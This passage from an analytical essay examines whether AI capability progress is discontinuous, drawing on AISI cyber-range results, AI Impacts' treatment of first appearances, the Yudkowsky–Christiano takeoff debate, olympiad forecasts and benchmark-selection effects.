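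The April scores come from a larger budget of 100 million tokens, so the two sets of scores aren't exactly comparable. AISI found that moving from the smaller budget to the larger one raised scores by up to 59 percent, so GPT-4o would probably have averaged between 1.7 and 2.7 steps with the larger budget. A linear trend from there to Opus 4.6's 16 steps rises by 0.74 to 0.79 steps a month. At that rate, Mythos Preview's six extra steps would have taken about eight months. They took two, so Mythos Preview was about six months ahead of the linear trend. It was roughly one month ahead of an exponential trend.

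The completion counts alone are weak evidence that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview differ in ability. If the two were equally good and completed three of their twenty combined attempts, all three completions would be Mythos Preview's by chance about one time in ten.

Later results have moved quickly:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Average steps | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
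| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Digital Watch's earlier *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported two completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5, so even the count for a single model can vary. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

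The July figures for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, come from an assessment by NIST, the US standards agency, in which the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. That leaves the step count little room to rise, so it will soon be unable to distinguish the best models from one another, though the completion count still can.

The two counts can rank models differently. Kimi K3 is about level with Opus 4.6, a model some five months older, by steps, but ahead of it by completions, having completed something that Opus 4.6 never did. The step count is probably the better guide to the gap, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two other recent models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

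However, a model's average number of steps is an imperfect guide to how often it finishes. Suppose every step had the same chance of success, *p*, and an attempt ended at the first failure. The average number of steps would be p + p² + … + p³², and the chance of finishing would be p³². A model averaging 16 steps would then finish about 22 percent of its attempts, and one averaging 22 steps about 46 percent. Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 all finished a smaller share than this calculation predicts. Some late steps are probably harder than the early ones, so a forecast based on average steps would have put the first completion too early.

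AISI has found that raising the token budget also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. It also calculates time horizons like METR's for cybersecurity, at 80 percent reliability, from a separate set of shorter tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the earlier trend on that measure too. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or part of a faster trend, partly because both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

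### When partial credit recovers an earlier trend

Partial credit suits the simulated attack because a model can't finish without completing the earlier steps, so one that averages 16 steps has made real progress towards finishing. The older models scored well above zero on this measure. AISI reported average steps before any model had finished, so nobody chose the measure to make Mythos Preview look less surprising.

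Loss can improve without any progress on the task. For example, a model that gives 99 percent probability to one of two answers and is right half the time has an average loss of 2.3. A larger model that gives both answers 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, which is 70 percent lower, but it is no better at identifying the right answer. The Brier score also improves, from 0.49 to 0.25.

On the three multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues examined with LaMDA, loss fell for the wrong answers as well as the right ones, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at about the size where accuracy rose. The smooth early fall in loss on these tasks therefore mostly reflected the less extreme probabilities, and a researcher who treated it as the ability's earlier trend would have dated the ability too early.

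Edit distance can mislead in a similar way. If the right answer has four digits and a model writes ten, correcting it takes at least six deletions. A later model that has only learned to stop after four digits will score much better without being any better at addition. A researcher can remove such gains by comparing each model with a simple baseline, such as random digits of the right length, and counting only the improvement over it.

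If some models score above zero on both measures, the researcher can also check whether partial scores predict complete successes. If they do, the partial scores of older models are a reasonable substitute for the missing trend. If complete successes begin only after some other change, as with the diverging probabilities for LaMDA, the earlier partial scores measure a different ability.

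## Does setting aside first appearances hide real discontinuities?

Partial credit can reveal an earlier trend only if older models score above zero with it. If they don't, the first good score is a jump from zero, and AI Impacts leaves such jumps out of its count of discontinuities. Some critics think these jumps are the most important events in AI. If so, the count could stay low while models gained one major ability after another.

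### Why AI Impacts sets them aside

AI Impacts regards zero-to-one jumps as common and mostly uninteresting, but it also considers an argument against ignoring them, which it calls "starting high". The first roller coaster trivially raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one. It also raised the most joy a roller coaster had caused from zero to some positive amount, and people care about joy. A new technology might likewise start at a high value on a measure that matters, and a count of discontinuities that leaves out first steps would miss that jump.

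Some features clearly start high. The first aeroplane flew neither far nor fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had worked up to that width from much smaller aeroplanes. AI Impacts was asking about AGI, which might be especially likely to start high because it would be such a new kind of thing. If a fully developed AGI would far exceed anything available today, the first working version might too.

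AI Impacts replies that an important new technology would also move some broader measure. People value a technology because it serves a purpose, and they were usually already serving that purpose by other means. A measure of how well they served it would therefore have a history, and a sudden large improvement would appear there as an ordinary discontinuity. For example, AI Impacts finds it hard to imagine an AI with a new trait revolutionising the economy without a sudden change in people's ability to turn resources into profit. It thinks this is why the known examples of starting high tend to be unimportant.

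Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to petroleum. He expects that petroleum use rose suddenly, as happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one, but he thinks the relevant question is whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances also rose suddenly. The same question applies to the MOSFET, the kind of transistor in most modern chips. It first appeared in 1959, but data from the economist William Nordhaus show almost no change at that time in how fast computations per dollar were improving.

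Nuclear weapons were an important first appearance, but they also brought a jump of thousands of years of progress in energy per weight, a measure that predates them. Leaving out first appearances therefore doesn't hide this discontinuity.

AI Impacts says it would take "starting high" more seriously if it saw a technology that started high on an interesting measure without a discontinuity in any broader, previously improving measure. It also concedes that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures.

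### How a broad measure can miss a jump

A broad measure averages over many activities, so a huge change in one of them may barely affect it. Suppose the cost of office work falls by 2 percent a year, and a new model suddenly does one kind of office work for a hundredth of the old price. If that work makes up a thousandth of all spending, the total cost falls by about 0.1 percent, or 18 days of ordinary progress. If it makes up a fifth of spending, the total falls by almost 20 percent, or about 11 years of progress. The work would have to make up about 18 percent of spending to produce a ten-year jump, AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

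AI Impacts could answer that the thousandth was never important. That is reasonable if importance means effect on the whole economy, but people who do that work for a living would disagree. The reply to "starting high" therefore works best for abilities that affect a large share of what the broad measure covers.

A delay between a new ability and its effects on the world can also hide a jump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to transform the world abruptly, raised this problem in a debate with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual change (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky argued that designing a vaccine already takes only a day but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designed vaccines in an hour would hardly change when people got them. He also cited AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Unlike its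 predecessor, it was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes, but neither program had yet had much effect on the world.

A researcher can avoid most of this delay by choosing a narrower measure than economic output. The cost of working out a protein's shape, for example, would fall as soon as laboratories trusted AlphaFold. That cost also has a history, because scientists were determining shapes by experiment long before AlphaFold. But a narrower measure is harder to choose, since it must be broad enough to include the older methods and narrow enough to respond quickly.

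### What perplexity did not predict

Commenters on the same debate argued at length about GPT-3. Matthew Barnett had estimated that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of trend in perplexity on Penn Treebank. He initially attributed much of the excitement to OpenAI's "marketing", a word he later withdrew. Gwern replied that the marketing had consisted of posting the paper, and that much of the early reaction had been dismissive.

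Gwern's main objection was that perplexity does not indicate which abilities a model has. In bits per character, another way of expressing perplexity, a model at 0.95 was a toy, one at 0.90 was largely useless and one at 0.80 was useful, but nobody could have told from those numbers where usefulness began. According to Gwern, a forecaster with only the perplexity trend could not have predicted whether few-shot learning would arrive at a hundred million parameters or a hundred billion, what ability would follow programming, or how low perplexity had to go before a company could support itself by selling access to a model.

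Gwern asked Barnett to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 how GPT-2 would behave at about 1.5 billion parameters and that few-shot learning would appear at about ten times that size. Barnett could not name anyone, but answered that this was a much more specific question than whether language models would reach roughly GPT-3's measured performance.

Gwern's objection is right for abilities on which models still scored near the floor. Wei and colleagues later searched the loss curves of LaMDA models for a warning that accuracy was about to rise, and found none. The objection is weaker for abilities with some earlier scores. Gwern's list included the date at which models would solve Winograd schemas, but GPT-2 had already raised the record on that test to 70.7 percent in 2019, so forecasters had earlier results to extrapolate from.

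An ability can be hard to predict without being discontinuous, and the reverse is also possible. One commenter on the debate illustrated this with Go. Suppose the rating of the best Go program rises by 400 points a year on the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use to compare strength. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Year | Program's rating compared with the best human | Games the program should win |
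|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 below | 1% |
| 2 | 400 below | 9% |
| 3 | Equal | 50% |
| 4 | 400 above | 91% |

The ratings rise in a straight line, but the win rate in the third year is about four years ahead of a linear trend. Anyone who knew the human player's rating could have forecast this jump. With few-shot learning, perplexity followed a fairly straight line, but forecasters did not know at what perplexity the ability would appear.

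Gwern also criticised AI Impacts for treating the image recognition trend as evidence that deep learning was unimportant. AI Impacts' page on AlexNet claims only that AlexNet was not a discontinuity on ImageNet. But Gwern's underlying argument is good. In this view, progress consists of many S-shaped curves, one for each major idea, and each curve eventually flattens. The overall trend stays steady only because people keep finding new ideas. An invention that keeps a trend going counts for nothing on the years-of-progress measure, even if the trend would have stopped without it.

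### Smooth lines that people find afterwards

Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and argued further that after any sudden event, people can look back and find some quantity that had been rising smoothly. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80 percent slower than their first successful aeroplane. Yudkowsky compared the gradualists' use of smooth trends to a shell game because they point to a smooth measure and then expect the abilities that matter to be smooth too.

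He thinks the important events are milestones that are hard to define even in hindsight. He described GPT-3's milestone as starting to be useful through prompts alone, without retraining. Forecasters could predict such milestones from a smooth line only if they had seen the same history on other planets and knew where on the line each milestone fell.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, gives a simple version of this argument. In its example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. The underlying rate of progress is the same every year, but when the AI goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on a benchmark, and when it goes from 66 to 200, it changes everything in society.

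Yudkowsky's claim about hindsight can be partly tested by checking whether researchers named a smooth measure before the event. Before GPT-3, OpenAI expected prediction loss to keep falling with model size according to a known pattern, and it did. Yudkowsky credited Dario Amodei, who worked on the GPT models at OpenAI, with predicting GPT-2 and GPT-3. But the measure people had named was loss, and nobody in the debate gave an example of someone who had named a smooth measure of few-shot learning beforehand.

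The commenter who raised the Go example also argued against discarding first appearances for a separate reason. Total economic value from horses probably followed smooth trends for most of history. The events that explain those trends are the ones that started them or changed their direction, such as the first taming of a horse, the invention of stirrups and the arrival of the car. Someone trying to understand this history, and not only extrapolate the latest trend, learns most from the starts and stops. Zero-to-one jumps are starts, so a method that sets them aside loses this information even if it counts discontinuities correctly.

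### Are the jumps only where measurement is poor?

Barnett found it "a bit suspicious" that the continuous quantities were easy to measure and the discontinuous ones were hard. He acknowledged this was not decisive, since people's impressions are often difficult to put into numbers. He also objected that the others had claimed GPT-3 broke trends but had not shown what progress looked like before it.

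GPT-3's use of invented words supports his suspicion, since the evidence for that ability is five sentences with no score. Arithmetic is evidence against it, because accuracy on a test of 2,000 three-digit addition problems jumped from 8 to 80 percent between the two largest models.

Edouard Harris, another commenter, agreed that arithmetic was both measurable and sudden, but suggested that the ability improves gradually with model size and that the jump comes from the gap between models. Developers increase model size in large steps, and performance on a task tends to follow an S-shaped curve, so one step can carry a model from the bottom of the curve to halfway up or beyond. If addition follows such a curve between GPT-3 and the next smaller model, a model with about 48 billion parameters, midway between them on a logarithmic scale, would have scored around 38 percent. Brown and colleagues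 trained no model of that size.

Harris didn't find this reassuring, because the same gap could take a dangerous ability from negligible to considerable in one generation, without warning. He also thought it telling that gradualists had made so few predictions about particular abilities. A reliable way to forecast what a larger model could do would be worth a lot of money, so people would presumably use it if they had it. He noted one possible exception, OpenAI's large bet that larger models would be more capable.

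In response to the suggestion that GPT-3 was the first commercially successful language model, Barnett said that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue, so he did not think this distinguished AI from other products. He expected revenue to grow fairly continuously afterwards. This is AI Impacts' position applied to sales, and whether it holds depends on how much revenue the first successful product brings in.

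Christiano suggested judging such jumps by comparing the value of what research produces with the amount spent on it, and he is surprised when the value is far greater. If an industry spends a billion dollars a year on a technology and goes from no profit to a billion dollars a year, he isn't much surprised. He is surprised if somebody spends a billion and then earns a hundred billion a year. The years-of-progress formula fails when the earlier value is zero, but this test still works because it compares the first value with the investment instead of an earlier rate of growth.

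It also explains why he found AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, unsurprising. He thinks such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where the best earlier work came from an individual programmer, and he estimated their size at a few years of progress. Few-shot prompting was similarly neglected before 2020, so on his reasoning a large gain there would mainly be evidence that OpenAI was the first to invest heavily in it.

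### Shah and Kokotajlo on GPT-3

Shah accepts that language models learn arithmetic quite discontinuously. He compares this with the first aeroplane, which also took an ability from nothing to something but had little immediate effect on anything people cared about. He therefore thinks such jumps are mostly irrelevant to the larger question of whether AI will leap ahead around the time it reaches human-level ability.

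Shah gives several reasons to think such a leap is unlikely. Sempere's data suggest that about a quarter of technologies have a big discontinuity at some point. A discontinuity at a particular moment is less likely, so he puts the chance for AI well below a quarter. Researchers have also worked on AI for about sixty years, and he expects the easy discoveries in a heavily studied field to be gone. He also distinguishes a jump in technology from a jump in spending. If OpenAI got better results by spending more along a curve it already knew, any surprise comes from the decision to spend.

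The aeroplane comparison fits few-shot learning quite well, because the ability started low and even GPT-3 trailed fine-tuned systems on most benchmarks. But Shah's list of technologies includes nuclear weapons, which went from no effect to an enormous one in a single step. He answers that people could have predicted that jump from the new physics behind it, though he admits this may be hindsight. His position depends on there being no comparable discovery ahead in AI, which the history of GPT-3 cannot establish.

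Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, disagrees with Shah. He thinks forecasters should look for a jump on any strategically important dimension, rather than check only one natural measure of a system. GPT-3 could have been on trend in perplexity and still have been a discontinuity in reasoning, common sense or writing code.

This makes a discontinuity much easier to find. If a new model had a 5 percent chance of a big jump on each of twenty unrelated abilities, the chance of at least one jump would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Real abilities are related, so the true figure would be lower, but a long list still makes some jump likely. One person in the 2021 discussion expected at least a hundred cases by 2030 in which making a model a hundred times larger led to disproportionate gains, but placed this view slightly closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's.

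Even by this generous standard, Kokotajlo doubted that GPT-3 was a discontinuity on any important dimension. He cited Shah's argument that GPT-3 continued the trend of the earlier GPT models, including the trend in spending. But Shah had made that argument only about perplexity, and he replied that it did not apply to the other abilities Kokotajlo had listed. Kokotajlo may be right, but an unbroken spending trend is weak evidence about an ability that nobody had measured.

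### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano thought the argument would not progress until both sides made predictions. He offered to forecast jobs, revenue or any benchmark, and said Yudkowsky should propose something else if he disliked these. Christiano suggested that income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would not have the right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if large numbers of programmers adopted it within two.

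Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a disagreement they could test. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until a sudden catastrophe, so their predictions look the same until the catastrophe. They did find one disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for secondary school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would be capable of a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano first said less than 4 percent, then raised this to 8 percent after looking at problems from past contests.

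Christiano had also explained how much a series of such forecasts could show. Suppose he gave each of eight events a 4 percent chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12 percent. If none happened, the result would favour Christiano by a factor of

(0.96 / 0.88)^8 ≈ 2.0

If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by

(0.12 / 0.04) × (0.88 / 0.96)^7 ≈ 1.6

Eight such forecasts would therefore provide only modest evidence either way.

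In the summer of 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this at least a 16 percent chance and Christiano 8 percent, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two. Someone who had thought them equally likely to be the better forecaster on this question should now give Yudkowsky about a two-thirds chance.

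The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gold medal is evidence that AI's mathematical ability improved faster over four years than Christiano expected, but it is much weaker evidence that progress was sudden. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. The medal was therefore a milestone, but ability did not leap at that moment, and fast gradual progress would have produced the same result.

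The gold medal is also a threshold, and the score it requires changes from year to year. Christiano noticed that four correct answers had been enough for gold in a fair number of years. A system that solved exactly four problems every year would win gold in some years and miss it in others, so a chart of gold medals could show sudden changes even if the system stayed the same. He also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, a measure he thought was less noisy. Neither company's 2025 system solved the hardest problem.

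### Did a broader measure jump with GPT-3?

AI Impacts' reply to "starting high" implies that if GPT-3's few-shot learning was an important discontinuity, it also caused a jump in something people were already tracking. Adding three-digit numbers, for example, was new for language models, but calculators had done it perfectly for decades, so GPT-3 did not improve on what machines in general could add. That supports leaving its addition scores out of a count of important jumps, even though they look sudden by almost any calculation.

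Another broader measure is the best score by any method on standard language benchmarks, which GPT-3 rarely raised. Accuracy from a fixed number of labelled examples more closely matches the purpose of few-shot learning. By that measure, GPT-3 was within about two months of a rough linear trend on the small RTE dataset. But that trend depends on pattern training, which could only choose among fixed answers. So neither measure covers tasks where GPT-3 wrote free text from a few examples, which is where a hidden jump is most plausible.

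The cost of building a language application might cover them. Before GPT-3, a company usually had to collect labelled examples and train a model for each task, or pay people to do the work. A prompt removed most of the cost of starting, but a very large model costs more each time somebody uses it. Take an invented case in which labelling and training cost $2,000 and each later use costs 0.1 cents, while the prompted model costs nothing to set up and 2 cents per use. The prompted model is cheaper up to

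$2,000 / ($0.02 − $0.001) ≈ 105,000 uses

and dearer after that. GPT-3 could have brought a sudden fall in the cost of applications that people use rarely and none at all for popular ones. To measure the size of that fall, a researcher would need to know what companies paid for comparable applications in the years before 2020. The participants in the 2021 debate gave no such figures.

Revenue is the measure closest to AI Impacts' own example of turning resources into profit. GPT-3 could earn nothing from outside developers until OpenAI opened its service to them, so its sales had a zero-to-one jump whatever their size. Christiano's test, which compares a model's value with its training cost, is more useful here. If GPT-3's training cost $5 million, as estimated earlier, he would not be surprised by a value ten times that, or $50 million, in a case somebody had picked for its success. A return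 as extreme as the one he called crazy would be about $500 million a year. The real thresholds are higher, because the $5 million leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. The commenter who raised GPT-3's revenue supposed that it was a commercial success but gave no sales figures, and Christiano had no figures for machine translation, the obvious older industry to compare it with.

AI Impacts' argument therefore holds for GPT-3 on the measures that have data, but these mostly leave out the tasks where GPT-3's abilities were newest. If the cost of producing short pieces of acceptable text fell suddenly in 2020, that would be a discontinuity in a broader measure. It would have been missed because nobody had compiled the broader record, not because the zero-to-one jump in few-shot scores was left out.

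### Tests that people write because models fail them

The people who write benchmarks can also create the appearance of a sudden start by choosing questions that current models get wrong, as the makers of HellaSwag did. Suppose there are twelve tasks and the best model learns one more each year. At the end of the sixth year, somebody builds a benchmark from the six tasks it still fails:

| Year | Score on all twelve tasks | Score on the six-task benchmark |
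|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 0% |
| 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 7 | 58% | 17% |
| 8 | 67% | 33% |

The models improve at the same rate throughout, but the benchmark shows no progress for six years and then an infinitely large jump.

Something similar may have happened with BIG-bench. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, a commenter called RomanS reported preliminary results in which the average score rose roughly with the logarithm of model size up to about ten billion parameters, and much faster after that. Some tasks went suddenly from near zero to almost human level. He thought this was an alarming sign of how progress might accelerate.

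Another commenter suggested that contributors had probably submitted tasks that small models could not do. Including tasks that small models already solved would have raised the early part of the curve and made the later part less steep. RomanS agreed that this was possible. As he understood it, the organisers had accepted almost every submission and rejected the rest mainly for technical reasons such as copyright, so any selection came from the contributors, who tended to submit the hardest text tasks they could imagine. The preliminary average also covered only about 90 of the 206 tasks.

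The benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper give a partial check on the task-selection explanation, since other researchers had written most of them earlier for other systems. The second commenter saw no real acceleration on them except in arithmetic, which Brown and colleagues had added. This fits the explanation, but the GPT-3 family has only one model above 13 billion parameters, so acceleration in that range would be hard to see. The commenter also admitted that real acceleration could explain the BIG-bench results.

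METR's 2025 time horizon study gives clearer evidence because it includes both hard and easy tasks. GPT-4 scored 23 percent on HCAST, the set of longer tasks, which is about 39 years ahead of a linear trend through the scores entered for GPT-3 (0 percent) and GPT-3.5 (1 percent). On the short tasks alone, GPT-4 is behind trend, because scores had almost no room left to rise. When the two sets are combined on a common scale, the time humans need for each task, GPT-4 is about eighteen months ahead of an exponential trend.

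A jump of thirty-nine years would count as a substantial discontinuity and one of eighteen months would not, although the models are the same. Part of the difference arises because one figure uses a linear trend and the other an exponential trend, but the short tasks made it possible to fit an exponential from GPT-2 onwards. The HCAST figure is also fragile, because it depends on a 1 percent score that METR had rounded.

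The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about half a percent in March 2026 to over 60 percent by September. The test had no games easy enough to separate the models of 2024 and 2025, so its scores cannot show whether the skill arrived suddenly or how quickly it had been developing before March.

### Abilities that nobody tests

Missing tests cause the opposite problem, because an ability that nobody measures can appear suddenly without showing up as a jump in the record. AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in trends that people had suggested and that it could find data for, so its search would miss an ability that nobody had noticed. Christiano's proposed bets would miss it too, since both sides have to name the quantity first. Yudkowsky complained that the right milestone is much easier to name in hindsight.

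Few-shot learning itself nearly went unmeasured. A 2018 list of important measures would probably have included translation quality and accuracy after fine-tuning, but not accuracy when a model is given examples in its prompt.

People sometimes discover an ability only after a model has had it for a while, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. Late discovery can also make an ability seem to jump, because its first measured score is high and there are no earlier scores to compare it with.

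In 2026, a model's abilities can still go unnoticed for a while, even on a well-known test. OpenAI reported that changing two settings had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Somebody had a reason to retry that test with different settings, but nobody can count the abilities that no one has tried to test for even once. There is therefore no good estimate of how many discontinuities are missing for this reason.
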